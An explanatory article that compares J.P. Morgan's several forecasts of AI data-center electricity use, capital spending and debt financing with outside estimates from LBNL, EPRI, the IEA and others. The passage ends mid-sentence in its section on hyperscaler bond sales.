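# J.P. Morgan's estimates of AI data-center electricity demand and infrastructure spending

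## Who makes the estimates and what they measure

Data centers are buildings that house computer servers and the equipment to power and cool them. Training and running artificial intelligence models takes a great many servers, and since about 2023 the technology companies that own the largest data centers have spent so heavily on them that electric utilities, bond investors and governments have become involved. Over the same period JPMorgan Chase, the largest bank in the United States, has published estimates of how much electricity AI data centers will use, what they will cost to build (more than $5 trillion by 2030, in its best-known forecast), how that cost compares with the size of the economy, and who will lend the money.

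J.P. Morgan has several forecasts, but news reports usually attribute the numbers to "J.P. Morgan" as though there were only one. Different groups inside the bank write for different readers, count different companies and update on different dates. Their figures for the largest technology companies' spending in 2026 range from $650 billion to nearly $791 billion.

### The groups behind the name

Michael Cembalest is chairman of market and investment strategy at J.P. Morgan Asset & Wealth Management, the division that invests money for institutions and individuals. He writes "Eye on the Market", a series of long, chart-heavy and often caustic papers for the division's clients, which anyone can download. Most of his electricity figures appear in the series' annual energy paper. In *Michael Cembalest Does the Math on the Energy Transition*, a 2026 episode of the podcast Columbia Energy Exchange,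 he said that plenty of agencies already make projections for 2035 and 2050, and that his own aim was "a forensic analysis of where we are". In *Smothering Heights*, his outlook for the year, Cembalest (2026) says that the views are his own judgment, may differ from those of other parts of the bank, and should not be treated as J.P. Morgan Research.

Colleagues in the same division publish shorter notes, also free to read. *Can credit markets absorb the AI buildout?* (Jackson and Liu, 2026) forecasts $279 billion of bond sales by the biggest cloud companies in 2026. *AI's next act doesn't have to choose* (Gupta and Roberts, 2026), written for wealth-management customers, discusses whether the spending was starting to pay for itself.

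J.P. Morgan Research is a separate operation that supplies analysis to investors who trade stocks, bonds and commodities. Its credit strategists, led by Tarek Hamid, study bonds and loans. They produced the $5 trillion forecast in November 2025 and updated it in June and November 2026. They also measure existing debt. Bloomberg Law's *At $1.2 Trillion, More High-Grade Debt Now Tied to AI Than Banks* (2025) reports that the analysts Nathaniel Rosenbaum, Erica Spear and colleagues identified 75 companies closely tied to AI. These companies owed $1.2 trillion of high-grade debt, or 14% of that market, compared with 11.7% for US banks. Research's head of global equity strategy, Mislav Matejka, said on the J.P. Morgan podcast *2026 mid-year outlook* (2026) that AI stocks made up almost half the weight of the S&P 500.

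That podcast is public, but Research's full reports go to clients, and most other people read about them second-hand. 金融界's *摩根大通预计到2030年 AI基础设施建设总花费将达5.5万亿美元* (2026) covered the June 2026 update in Chinese, and Sabah's *Yapay zeka yatırımlarında rekor beklenti! JPMorgan 2028'e dikkat çekti* (2026) covered the November one in Turkish. Press summaries keep the headline number but tend to omit the list of companies behind it. J.P. Morgan's *2026 Mid-Year Outlook* (2026) comes from the wealth managers and is separate from the Research podcast of nearly the same name.

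The investment bank arranges loans, bonds and share sales for companies that build data centers. Its public website has articles that explain the market to potential clients, and some of these also include forecasts.

### What the bank stands to gain

J.P. Morgan makes money when AI companies borrow, because banks earn fees on such deals that generally grow with the amount raised. In an article on data-center finance, its investment bank describes some of its own deals. It made two construction loans, totaling $9.6 billion, for the Texas campus of Stargate, the data-center program of OpenAI and its partners. In April 2026 it led a $5.25 billion offering for CoreWeave, which rents out AI computing. In June 2026 it led a $4.25 billion bond sale for a data center that the developer Hut 8 is building, also in Texas. John Servidea, who co-heads investment-grade finance at the bank, calls AI financing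 "the biggest secular theme in our professional lifetimes".

The bank's commercial interest is easiest to see in what its staff emphasize. Hamid's team wrote in November 2025 that the real question was how to structure financings "to access every capital market", according to Bloomberg Law's *AI's $5 Trillion Cost Needs Every Debt Market, JPMorgan Says* (2025). That may well be right given the sums involved, but it also fairly describes the service the bank sells. The investment bank's article does discuss scarce power, overbuilding and the concentration of debt in a few companies, but Servidea concludes there, as one would expect from someone in his job, that investors are doing careful research and the market is healthy.

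It is harder to show that this interest biases the estimates. According to Sabah, Hamid and Rosenbaum's November 2026 report forecast that growth in AI spending could drop sharply in 2028, which an underwriter has little incentive to publicize. Goldman Sachs competes for the same deals and so has much the same incentive, yet it expected $1.2 trillion of AI capital spending in 2027, while J.P. Morgan expected $1.4 trillion, according to 中财网's *摩根大通：2027年AI债融资4500亿后进入平台期* (2026).

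Cembalest has criticized borrowers by name. In September 2025 he argued that Oracle's shares and debt were overpriced, although Oracle is a partner in Stargate, whose campus the bank was financing. In *Rear Window*, Cembalest (2026) lists that call among those he got right. This is good evidence about Cembalest but weaker evidence about Research, because he works in another division with other customers. His division also has a stake, since the wealth managers' mid-year outlook suggests that clients consider owning companies that benefit from data-center spending. Even so, J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *AI-conscious asset allocation*, from an advisory group that Cembalest chairs, warns that the technology companies' financial strength may "sustain overinvestment long past the point of adequate returns".

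The conflict of interest is therefore a reason to check each forecast's inputs and compare the forecast with outside estimates. Readers can't infer from it which way a given figure is wrong, or by how much.

### Three figures for one year

A hyperscaler is a company that runs cloud computing at the largest scale, such as Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet or Meta. Some counts also include Oracle. Capital expenditure, or capex, is money spent on long-lived assets such as buildings, chips and power equipment. Between June and August 2026, three parts of J.P. Morgan published figures for hyperscaler capex in 2026.

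| Group | 2026 capex | Date | Companies | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research | $650 billion | 24 June 2026 | "Hyperscalers", with no list in press accounts | Own forecast |
| Investment bank | $697 billion | Undated; June 2026 or later | Five largest US hyperscalers, unnamed | J.P. Morgan estimate |
| Wealth management | Nearly $791 billion | 7 August 2026, with data from 3 August | Amazon, Microsoft, Google, Meta, Oracle | Bloomberg consensus of analysts |

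The Research figure comes from its mid-year outlook, which Estrada (2026), in *What bubble?*, summarized and which Fortune (2026) dates to 24 June.

The gap between the top and bottom rows is $141 billion, more than a fifth of the lower figure, partly because the estimates were made at different times. The investment bank notes that its estimate had risen by $173 billion since the start of the year, which means it began near $524 billion. That increase is larger than the current gap between the three groups' estimates. LPL Research, part of a US brokerage, put the consensus at more than $750 billion in *What AI's Next Act Might Look Like*, using Bloomberg data from 30 June for the same five companies that Gupta and Roberts count. By 3 August, as second-quarter results came in, the consensus had risen to nearly $791 billion.

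The difference in dates cannot explain the whole gap, because Research published its $650 billion estimate only six days before the consensus for those five companies stood above $750 billion. If Research left out Oracle, that would explain part of the gap. For 2027, Research expected more than $1.1 trillion and Gupta and Roberts expected more than $1 trillion, so the disagreement largely disappears. Research may therefore have placed in 2027 some of the spending that other analysts placed in 2026.

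Estimates for "2026" may also cover different months. LPL Research notes that Oracle's fiscal year ends on 31 May. It treats the other four as calendar-year companies, but Microsoft's fiscal year ends on 30 June. Forecasters who add up fiscal years get a different total from those who convert everything to calendar years, and when spending is growing steeply, a half-year difference is worth tens of billions of dollars.

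The $791 billion figure is the best documented of the three, since it comes with named companies, a date and a data source. It also owes the least to J.P. Morgan's own analysis, because it is a consensus, which averages the forecasts of analysts at many firms. Gupta and Roberts write as though the companies had already spent the money, although almost five months of the year remained. The phrase "in the U.S." in their chart caption probably describes the companies rather than where the money is spent, since the chart's source note refers to capex as the companies report it, and they report worldwide totals.

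Two other figures are not comparable with those in the table. Cembalest wrote in September 2026 that hyperscalers had spent $870 billion over the previous 12 months, but his figure includes research and development, much of which goes on salaries, as well as capex. Hamid and Rosenbaum forecast in November that AI capex would nearly double to $1.4 trillion in 2027, which implies more than $700 billion for 2026. Their forecast covers AI spending across the industry, while the table covers all capex by a handful of companies, whether or not it is for AI.

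### Gigawatts, terawatt-hours and stages of construction

The electricity forecasts use two units that are easy to confuse. A gigawatt (GW) is a unit of power, the rate at which energy is used or supplied, and one GW is roughly the output of a large nuclear reactor. A terawatt-hour (TWh) is an amount of energy. A data center that drew 1 GW continuously for a year, or 8,760 hours, would use 8,760 gigawatt-hours, which is 8.76 TWh.

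Real sites draw less than that. Servers sit idle for part of the time, operators keep some capacity in reserve, and cooling needs change with the weather. The load factor captures this: it is the average power a site draws divided by the maximum it could draw. The conversion is then

annual energy in TWh = capacity in GW × 8.76 × load factor

and at a load factor of 60% the same 1 GW site uses about 5.3 TWh a year. Anyone who turns a forecast in gigawatts into one in terawatt-hours has to pick a load factor, and the choice can matter as much as the forecast itself. It also matters whether the gigawatts cover the whole site or only the servers, since cooling and other equipment come on top.

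Cembalest's example of Oracle shows the size of the effect. OpenAI agreed to pay Oracle $60 billion a year for computing that would need 4.5 GW, which he compares to 2.25 Hoover Dams or four nuclear plants. At full load 4.5 GW comes to 39 TWh a year; at 60% it comes to about 24. (The comparison with the dam holds for capacity only. A dam seldom runs at its full rating all year, so 2.25 Hoover Dams would supply far less energy than such a site would use.)

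When Cembalest wrote about those 4.5 GW, Oracle had not built the facilities and OpenAI did not yet earn enough to pay for them. The capacity had only been announced, the least certain of four stages that forecasts often mix together. The second stage is an interconnection request, a developer's application to connect a new load or power plant to the grid. Many of these projects never get built, and a developer may file in several places for a single data center, so the total of all requests overstates how much will be built. Capacity under construction is more certain, though it can still be years from using power. Meta's Hyperion complex in Louisiana, for example, already has its construction financing but is not due for completion until 2029. The fourth stage is operating capacity, the only one that draws electricity today.

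Projects can stall between any two of these stages. Scott Wilcoxen, who heads digital infrastructure investment banking at J.P. Morgan, describes multiyear waits for a grid connection. Cembalest reported in September 2026 that delays and local opposition were growing, with a temporary moratorium on data centers even in Texas. Some developers avoid the wait with behind-the-meter power, which is generated on site and does not pass through the public grid. Forecasts of data centers' total electricity use should include this power, but forecasts of grid demand may leave it out.

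### Financing terms

Operating cash flow is the cash a business generates from its operations before capital expenditure (capex), and free cash flow is what remains after capex. J.P. Morgan Research expected the hyperscalers' operating cash flow to pass $900 billion by 2027. Capex of $1.1 trillion would leave free cash flow of about minus $200 billion, which the companies would have to cover by borrowing, selling shares or drawing on their savings.

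Funding comes in several forms. Investment-grade, or high-grade, bonds are issued by borrowers that rating agencies judge unlikely to default. Leveraged finance covers bonds and loans of lower-rated companies; CoreWeave's April offering included such bonds. Structured products, or securitizations, are bonds backed by a pool of income such as data-center rents. Alternative capital comes from outside the public markets, chiefly from private credit funds; Hamid's team also counted governments as a possible source in the 2025 forecast. Equity is money from the owners, who bear losses first.

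Lenders can also choose between corporate debt, which the whole company owes, and project debt, for which they rely on the income of one site, usually under a long lease. Hut 8's June bond was project debt. A highly rated tenant had leased the entire data center for 15 years before the bond sale. The bond's loan-to-cost ratio, the share of the construction cost that lenders cover, was 95%.

Project debt is often held by a special-purpose vehicle (SPV), a separate company that exists to own one asset. Meta owns 20% of the SPV behind Hyperion, and funds of the investment firm Blue Owl own the rest. The Blue Owl side borrowed $27 billion, and Meta guaranteed much of the site's future value without taking the debt onto its own balance sheet. Cembalest calculates that including this debt raises Meta's net debt from 37% to 63% of a year's earnings before interest, tax and depreciation, which is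 still low for a large American company. Jackson and Liu report that a growing share of data-center bonds is sold privately and excluded from the main US corporate bond indices, so totals based on those indices miss part of the borrowing.

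## How much electricity data centers will need

In his annual energy papers, Michael Cembalest collects other people's forecasts of data-center electricity use and asks whether utilities and equipment makers could supply the power those forecasts imply. He publishes no forecast of his own. The main institutions that estimate annual consumption directly are Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory (LBNL), a US government laboratory; EPRI, a utility-funded research institute; and the International Energy Agency (IEA), an intergovernmental body.

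### Cembalest's energy papers, 2023 to 2026

*Growing Pains* (Cembalest, 2023) came out in March 2023, four months after ChatGPT, and had chapters on oil products, battery storage and burning garbage for power, but none on data centers.

Cembalest (2024), in *Electravision*, assumed that total US energy needs would change little over two decades, but warned that AI might prove this wrong. PJM, which runs the mid-Atlantic grid, had sharply raised its demand forecasts, entirely because of data centers. He also cited an estimate by Constellation Energy that AI could need more power than the country's future electric vehicles. Constellation sells electricity, so it benefits if customers and investors believe the estimate.

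In *Heliocentrism*, Cembalest (2025) instead asked whether data-center forecasts were overstated and quoted Paul Joskow of MIT, who pointed to strong incentives to make chips and software more efficient. Cembalest also cited a 2007 forecast by the US Energy Information Administration (EIA) that electricity demand would grow from about 4,500 TWh to 5,200 TWh by 2023, partly because of computers. Demand in 2023 was still about 4,500 TWh. The precedent is fair, but forecasts can also be too low. The same paper charts how the IEA underestimated solar power year after year.

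*Heliocentrism* also charts a projected rise in US electricity demand of 7% to 19% by 2030. Cembalest took the range from LBNL, the consultancy Rystad and others. It combines data centers, electric vehicles and heat pumps, with no separate figure for data centers. In J.P. Morgan's accompanying podcast, also titled *Heliocentrism* (2025), he described the upper end as what "some people are penciling in".

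By January 2026, Cembalest counted power among the four main risks in his outlook, *Smothering Heights*, which put data centers at 4% to 8% of US power demand and about two-thirds of projected growth. In March, Cembalest (2026) put them at 4% to 6% of demand in *Fighting Words*, an energy paper whose first and longest chapter is about data centers. He gives no source for either range and no reason for the change. On demand of 4,500 TWh, it lowers the top of the range from 360 TWh to 270 TWh. S&P Global's *2026 US Data Centers and Energy Report* puts US data center use at 366 TWh in 2025, just above the top of his January range and far above the top of his March range.

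### Checking the forecasts against physical limits

The closest these papers come to a demand model is a thought experiment in *Smothering Heights* about inference, the running of a finished AI model for its users. Cembalest supposes that 5 billion people each use about 1.6 million tokens a day, where tokens are the small units of text that models read and write. That is 8 quadrillion tokens a day, or about 93 billion a second. According to the research firm SemiAnalysis, a megawatt of current hardware can produce 1 million to 4 million tokens a second, so the world would need 23 to 92 GW for inference alone.

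He notes that only about 20 GW of the world's 125 GW of data centers could handle AI work. He then writes that existing AI capacity might cover this consumer demand, but 20 GW is below even the low end of his range. He says he does not mean the exercise as a projection, and its result depends heavily on the token assumption. At 25 queries a day and 500 tokens a query, which he calls a high-side estimate, each person would use 12,500 tokens a day, and the same arithmetic would give less than 1 GW.

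For training, the process of building a model, he relies on Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing. Epoch's calculation has three steps:

- With nothing to offset it, the power needed to train the most advanced models would grow fourfold each year.
- Developers have been spreading training over longer periods, by about 25% a year, which lowers the growth to about threefold.
- Chips have been doing about 40% more work per watt each year, which lowers it to 2.2-fold, roughly the growth seen so far.

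The steps are consistent, since dividing 4 by 1.25 and then by 1.4 gives about 2.3. Cembalest reports that Grok-3, a model from Elon Musk's company xAI, needed 150 to 200 MW in 2025. Five more years of 2.2-fold annual growth would raise that to 8–10 GW, within the 4 to 16 GW he gives for 2030. But the trend describes a single frontier training run. A run that drew 200 MW for a year would use 1.75 TWh, about 1% of what US data centers consume, so the 2.2-fold rate is not an estimate of growth for the sector as a whole.

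Cembalest's most striking demand figure comes from ERCOT, which operates most of the Texas grid. ERCOT projects about 200 GW of requests from new large loads, up from 56 GW in 2024, and data centers account for 70% of the total. Those 140 GW of data centers in one state exceed the 122 GW that J.P. Morgan's own credit strategists expected the whole world to add from 2026 to 2030. Most of it can't be real demand for this decade, because ERCOT's total includes projects whose developers have not yet submitted any studies. In *Heliocentrism*, Cembalest wrote that he paid little attention to wind and solar applications because "most queued projects never get built", but he does not apply the same discount to the Texas requests.

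The comparison with nuclear power has a similar weakness. OpenAI has announced four partnerships that would need 30.5 GW, which Cembalest equates to about 75% of the most nuclear capacity the United States ever completed in five years. The partners are Oracle, which supplies data centers, and NVIDIA, AMD and Broadcom, which supply chips. A data center that Oracle runs for OpenAI could hold chips from any of the other three, so adding the four deals may count some gigawatts twice. The OpenAI capacity was also only announced, while the nuclear capacity was completed. The comparison still shows how large the plans are. Cembalest adds that they would require about three times NVIDIA's 2025 shipments of AI processors.

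His claims about supply are better supported because they draw on information about factories and order books. Grid planners count only the share of a new plant's capacity that they can rely on when the system is under most strain, so a megawatt of solar counts for much less than a megawatt of gas. By that measure, the United States added only 25 GW in 2024. In the podcast on the March paper, J.P. Morgan's *Fighting Words* (2026), he compared this with 65 GW before the discount.

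Gas turbines are the obvious way to add reliable power, and three manufacturers (GE Vernova, Siemens and Mitsubishi) each have 20% to 25% of the world market. GE Vernova plans to raise annual output from 16 GW to 22 GW during 2026 and to 26 GW by mid-2028, but it expects that by the end of 2026 it will have sold every production slot through 2030. Germany, Japan, Saudi Arabia and China also want turbines. *Smothering Heights* puts delivery times at three to seven years for combined-cycle plants, which are efficient because they also generate power from waste heat, and reports that their cost doubled in two years to $2,500 per kilowatt.

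Generating power on site does not avoid this shortage, because three-quarters of the equipment planned for it runs on gas. On-site plants met less than 1% of data centers' demand in 2025, but the research firm Cleanview found that developers of 56 GW of the 190 GW of planned US data-center capacity now intend to build their own power plants.

Local opposition is another limit. At least 25 US data-center projects, with a combined demand of 4.7 GW, were canceled in 2025 after protests, four times as many as in 2024. Cembalest calls the canceled demand a meaningful share of the capacity due in the coming years. It is only 2.5% of Cleanview's 190 GW, but it would be a much larger share of what developers finish in a year.

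Together these limits are good reason to expect that much announced capacity will arrive late, but they aren't enough to produce an estimate for 2030. Cembalest said in the podcast that he expected a gap between US power supply and demand by the end of the decade, but that "nobody knows" how large it will be.

### The dispute over flexible data centers

Some analysts think the grid has more spare capacity than this suggests. Utilities build for the few hours a year when demand peaks, so many plants run below capacity the rest of the time. Most US combined-cycle gas plants produced between 50% and 75% of their maximum output in 2024. If data centers agreed to use less grid power at the peaks or switch to their own generators, the grid could serve more of them without new plants. Camus Energy, a software company, and Princeton University's Zero Lab argued in December 2025 that flexible connections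 and on-site power together would let data centers reach full operation years sooner, while keeping the grid reliable and lowering costs for other customers.

Monitoring Analytics, the independent market monitor for PJM, calls the idea that large data centers can do without new capacity "a regulatory fiction", because PJM has no authority to make them cut their electricity use. The monitor wants new data centers to wait in a queue until there is enough generation to serve them.

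Cembalest sides with the monitor. He points out that Google paid for the Camus and Princeton study, that gas plants need seven or eight weeks of maintenance a year, and that most data-center work is hard to interrupt because it serves users around the clock. Federal rules also limit when backup diesel generators may run, and a peak in demand does not count as an emergency.

Google's funding is a reason to check the study, but it doesn't show an error. Plants do need maintenance, but eight weeks is about 15% of a year, so a plant could still run up to 85% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 75%. The monitor's objection is the most serious, but it concerns enforcement more than engineering, so it may not apply everywhere. A June 2025 Texas law lets ERCOT order sites above 75 MW to cut their electricity use if they connect from the end of 2025 onward. PJM itself has proposed a "Connect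 and Manage" arrangement under which large loads would accept cuts. Flexibility matters to the electricity forecasts mainly because it would let more data centers open by 2030, since cutting use for a few hours a year saves very little energy.

The evidence on prices is also mixed. Adjusted for inflation, average US power prices have risen only from 13 to 15 cents per kilowatt-hour since 2022, and LBNL found that from 2019 to 2024 prices tended to rise less in states where demand grew more. But Monitoring Analytics attributed to data centers about 75% of a $12.5 billion jump in PJM's payments for reserve capacity, and a 2025 working paper on Virginia found that a new data center raised local wholesale prices by 7.3%.

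### The LBNL, EPRI and IEA estimates

| Source | Region | Base year | Target year | Range | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LBNL, December 2024 | United States | 2023: 176 TWh | 2028 | 325–580 TWh, or 6.7%–12% of US electricity | Count of installed equipment |
| EPRI, May 2024 | United States | 2023: about 152 TWh | 2030 | About 196–404 TWh, or 4.6%–9.1% of US electricity | Four assumed growth rates |
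| IEA, April 2025 | World | 2024: about 415 TWh | 2030 and 2035 | 945 TWh in 2030 (base case); 700–1,700 TWh in 2035 (all cases) | Equipment model with four cases |

LBNL calculates its total by first estimating how many servers of each type are installed, based on shipments and assumptions about how long each type stays in use. It multiplies those numbers by the average power each type draws, adds storage and networking equipment, and scales up the result for cooling and other overheads. The range for 2028 reflects different assumptions about future shipments, how hard operators run the machines and how they cool them. This method counts equipment that companies have actually bought, but it can miss delays in switching it on. Cembalest reports that finished data centers in Santa Clara, California, stood empty in late 2025 because the local utility could not yet supply them with power.

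EPRI's *Powering Intelligence* (2024) projects data-center load from its 2023 level at growth rates of 3.7%, 5%, 10% and 15% a year. The 3.7% rate comes from a financial projection that predates ChatGPT, and the 5% rate comes from an expert assessment that EPRI commissioned. The percentages in the table assume that all other US electricity use grows by 1% a year. EPRI does not say which scenario is most likely.

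The two American studies differ more than they appear to in the table. Their estimates for 2023, which had already ended when both were published, are 24 TWh apart. At EPRI's fastest rate, data centers would use about 306 TWh in 2028, less than LBNL's lowest figure for that year. LBNL's range deserves more weight because it had seven more months of evidence, during which purchases of AI chips soared. EPRI has since updated its regional projections, so the May 2024 percentages no longer represent its current view.

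The IEA also models equipment, for the whole world. Its base case follows current industry plans and policies. AI spreads faster and builders meet fewer obstacles in the "Lift-Off" case, hardware and software improve more in the "High Efficiency" case, and adoption slows and bottlenecks persist in the "Headwinds" case. In January 2026, *Powering Data* (Prasad, Kim and Wagner, 2026) still used the base-case figure of 945 TWh.

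In that base case, US data centers use about 240 TWh more in 2030 than in 2024. A newer IEA report implies a similar increase. According to an Axios item reposted as *Data centers using a lot of electricity* (2026), the agency expects US demand to grow by 2% a year from 2026 to 2030, with about half of the growth coming from data centers. If demand starts at 4,500 TWh, half of five years' growth is about 235 TWh. Cembalest attributes a noticeably larger share of growth, two-thirds, to data centers. S&P's estimate is higher still, with US data centers using 728 TWh in 2030, an increase of 362 TWh in five years.

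Cembalest's figures cannot be used to check LBNL's, because LBNL is one of the sources for his 2025 demand chart. In 2026 he also took grid-connection times, price analysis and server utilization from LBNL. The bottom of his 4% to 6% range is close to LBNL's 4.4% for 2023. LBNL and the IEA are not fully independent either, since both depend on industry data about server shipments.

### Converting 122 GW into energy

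According to press accounts, J.P. Morgan's credit strategists forecast in November 2025 that 122 GW of data-center capacity would be added worldwide from 2026 to 2030. They based their cost estimate on this figure. Running at full load, the new capacity would use about 1,070 TWh of electricity a year (122 GW × 8,760 hours). At an average load of 60%, it would use about 640 TWh.

The IEA's base case has consumption growing by 530 TWh between 2024 and 2030. If it grows at a steady annual rate, about 60 TWh of that falls in 2025, leaving about 470 TWh for the five years in the strategists' forecast. At a 60% load factor, their forecast is more than a third higher than the IEA's. The two would match only at a load factor of 44%, which is low, but not far below the 50% LBNL assumed when it converted its own totals into gigawatts.

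S&P Global's *Multidimensional energy future* includes a scenario in which data centers worldwide use 1,550 TWh in 2030, and puts annual growth at 12% to 16%. If that growth rate applies to the scenario, use rises by 670 to 810 TWh over five years, which makes the strategists' 640 TWh look slightly cautious. Their 122 GW is therefore within the range of outside forecasts, but the range is so wide that this is only weak support for their estimate.

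The calculation is also rough. Sites that open during 2030 will run for only part of that year, and some older ones will close, so growth in consumption would be lower. Growth would be higher if the 122 GW covers only the computing equipment. Cembalest assumes elsewhere that a whole site draws 1.15 times as much power as its computers, which would raise the 640 TWh to about 740 TWh.

Cembalest's "data center utilization rates", which run from 40% for inference to 80% for training, measure how busy the servers are, so they do not belong in this conversion. Load factor depends on the power drawn, and an idle server still draws some. For example, a server that draws 40% of its maximum power when idle and runs at full power 40% of the time draws 64% of the maximum on average. Using the 40% figure would understate its consumption by more than a third. Spare capacity has the opposite effect, because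 a half-empty data center whose servers are busy has high utilization but a low load factor.

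## What the build-out will cost and who will lend the money

J.P. Morgan's credit strategists also base their cost forecast on the 122 GW of new capacity. Tarek Hamid's team published the first version on 10 November 2025 in a client report, "AI Capex – Financing the Investment Cycle", which J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *How is AI being monetized* cites. The headline figure has since risen from $5 trillion to $7 trillion, partly because the latest version covers different years.

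### From gigawatts to dollars

The full model is not public, but according to press accounts, the strategists estimate how much capacity the industry can build and what each gigawatt costs. InvestmentNews' *AI’s $5T data-center boom will dip into every debt market, JPMorgan says* (2025) reports that they thought only physical constraints such as computing hardware, land and energy would limit demand. They therefore forecast supply and assumed there would be enough customers. They did not expect developers to complete all their plans by 2030. J.P. Morgan Asset Management's *Insights on Artificial Intelligence* cites the same report for a potential 300 GW in planning, well over twice what the strategists expected to open by then.

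They later gave the first forecast's total as $5.1 trillion, which works out to about $42 billion per GW. Stijn Van Nieuwerburgh, an economist at Columbia Business School, arrives at nearly the same cost in *Financing the AI Buildout* (2026). He estimates that a typical 200 MW campus for training AI costs $8.2 billion, or $41 billion per GW. About two-thirds of that is computing equipment, and the rest is real estate and power infrastructure.

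This split probably explains why Estrada gives a much lower figure, $15 million per megawatt, in press coverage of the June 2026 update. That is $15 billion per GW, close to Van Nieuwerburgh's figure for a campus without its computers. Multiplying it by 122 GW gives $1.8 trillion, which leaves out most of the total cost.

The two estimates differ far more on how much will be built. Van Nieuwerburgh expects 183 GW in the United States alone by 2032, while J.P. Morgan's latest forecast is for 151 GW to be added worldwide in five years. Van Nieuwerburgh puts US investment from 2025 to 2032 at $10.3 trillion. About $7.5 trillion of that pays for the 183 GW, at $41 billion per GW, and the rest goes to sites that open later.

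Goldman Sachs starts with Wall Street's estimates of NVIDIA's future data-center revenue and infers the buildings and power the chips would need. It arrives at $765 billion of AI capex in 2026, rising to $1.6 trillion a year. The analysts say they don't try to forecast how much people will use AI, so their method, like J.P. Morgan's, can't show whether the investment will pay off.

### Comparing the three versions

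| Version | Years covered | Total cost | New capacity | Debt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| November 2025 | 2026–2030 | At least $5 trillion, later given as $5.1 trillion | 122 GW | Up to $3.25 trillion, if lenders fill the whole funding gap |
| June 2026 | Through 2030 | $5.5 trillion | Higher, but no figure in press accounts | $4.1 trillion |
| November 2026 | 2027–2031 | $7 trillion | 151 GW | $4.1 trillion |

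The first version also came with an upper figure of $7 trillion, which is unrelated to the $7 trillion figure from November 2026. InvestmentNews attributes the earlier figure to the bank's own calculation. Chase's *Top Market Takeaways*, a newsletter from the group's consumer bank, says only that "some estimates" go that high, so the figure may have come from other forecasters.

In June, J.P. Morgan raised its cost estimate by 8% and kept the same end date. In November, it raised the estimate by $1.5 trillion, but it also dropped 2026, a year of about $700 billion, and added 2031. If 2031 is an average year of $1.4 trillion, the change of years accounts for $0.7 trillion of the increase. The other $0.8 trillion would then be an increase of about 17% in the estimate for 2027 to 2030.

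Capacity is 24% higher than in the first version, and the cost per gigawatt has risen from $42 billion to $46 billion. The cost comparison is rough because the dollars and gigawatts counted in any five-year window are not for exactly the same projects. A good part of the money spent in 2027 will pay for capacity that opens in 2028 or later, according to 东方财富网's *摩根大通2027年展望* (2026), a detailed Chinese account of the bank's outlook for 2027.

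The strategists changed the timing of their forecast more than the total. In November 2025 they expected annual funding needs to grow from about $700 billion in 2026 to more than $1.4 trillion in 2030. Their figure for 2026 has held up well, but they now expect spending to reach $1.4 trillion in 2027, three years earlier than they had forecast.

Spending $1.4 trillion a year for five years comes to $7 trillion, so the new total leaves no room for growth after 2027. Even 5% annual growth would bring it to $7.7 trillion. This fits the strategists' warning of a sharp slowdown from 2028. They think the companies may be telling investors by the end of 2027 or early 2028 to expect roughly flat spending from quarter to quarter.

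J.P. Morgan's equity analysts are more optimistic about 2028 than its credit team. They expect capex at seven companies (the five hyperscalers, CoreWeave and SpaceX) to rise from $914 billion in 2026 to $1.706 trillion in 2027, and then by 19% to $2.03 trillion in 2028. These totals include non-AI spending, so only the growth rates can usefully be compared with the credit team's. If AI capex also grew by 19% in 2028, it would have to fall to about $1.3 trillion a year afterwards to stay within the credit team's $7 trillion.

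Other forecasters also expect a slowdown, according to 东方财富网's *AI资本开支狂飙进入尾声？* (2026). Morgan Stanley expects growth in cloud companies' capex to drop to 12% in 2028, and Vicky Redwood of Capital Economics expects AI investment to fall by about 10% that year. Forecasters agree less about 2027. The research firm Entext forecasts growth of around 25% for the largest AI companies, while J.P. Morgan expects AI capex to nearly double. A shortfall of that size in the first year would also lower the five-year total.

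### Where the money is supposed to come from

金融界 gives the June 2026 funding plan in full. The table sets it beside the November 2025 version.

| Source of funds | November 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Investment-grade bonds | $1.5 trillion | $2.1 trillion |
| Leveraged finance | $150 billion | $350 billion |
| Structured products | Up to $200 billion | $300 billion |
| Alternative capital | $1.4 trillion | $1.4 trillion |
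| Companies' internal cash | About $1.85 trillion (the remainder) | $1 trillion |
| New equity | No separate figure | $400 billion |
| Total | $5.1 trillion | $5.5 trillion |

In the June column, bonds, leveraged finance, structured products and alternative capital add up to $4.15 trillion, which matches the strategists' $4.1 trillion of debt apart from rounding. The strategists must therefore be counting all of the alternative capital as debt.

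In November 2025 the $1.4 trillion was the gap left after the strategists had added up what companies and public markets could provide. Seven months later the figure was still $1.4 trillion, although they had raised their estimate for the public debt markets by $0.9 trillion. The higher total cost used up $0.4 trillion of that increase, and most of the rest replaced money that the companies had been expected to put in themselves. Because the alternative-capital figure is what remains after everything else is counted, it includes the errors in all the other estimates.

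Debt makes up 75% of the June total, yet 东方财富网's *摩根大通：与AI相关的债券发行预计未来数年将保持火热* (2026) reports that loans cover 85% of project costs on average. The figures probably differ because the 85% applies only to projects that use borrowed money, while companies pay for some sites entirely from their own cash. In that case, $4.1 trillion of debt would cover 85% of the cost of about $4.8 trillion of projects, and the remaining $0.7 trillion of projects would need no loans.

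By November 2026 the strategists no longer expected such generous lending to last. Debt had covered 70% to 95% of the cost of data-center and chip projects that year, but they expected it to cover about 60% for most projects from 2027 on, as debt markets neared their limits and lenders became more cautious. Their debt estimate stayed at $4.1 trillion while the total rose by $1.5 trillion, so equity accounts for the whole increase, rising from $1.4 trillion to $2.9 trillion.

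Most of this equity is supposed to come from the companies' own cash flow. If the hyperscalers supplied all of it, they would use 55% of the operating cash flow that J.P. Morgan expects them to generate over the five years. This implies operating cash flow of a little over $1 trillion a year, which they can reach only if their existing businesses keep growing. The strategists also hope that by 2028 AI operations will generate enough cash to cover a good part of the equity, which depends on the revenue discussed in the next section.

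### Why rich companies are borrowing

Cembalest shows that as late as the third quarter of 2025, American technology and communications companies were financing very little of their capex and dividends with debt, unlike in the late 1990s. But J.P. Morgan Asset Management calculates that capex took about 60% of the five largest hyperscalers' operating cash flow in 2025 and would take essentially all of it in 2026, pushing their free cash flow below zero for the first time. Van Nieuwerburgh also dates the turn to negative free cash flow to 2026.

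With capex near $800 billion, about equal to operating cash flow, the companies have little choice but to borrow unless they build less or run down their savings. In June 2026 Hamid's team suspected that they were borrowing while credit was cheap and saving their cash in case the economy weakened and loans became expensive. That was plausible when J.P. Morgan Research still expected 2026 capex of $650 billion.

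Bond sales followed the same course. Jackson and Liu count $17 billion of hyperscaler bonds in 2024, $109 billion in 2025 and $194 billion in the first half of 2026 alone. Forecasts for the full year had trouble keeping up:

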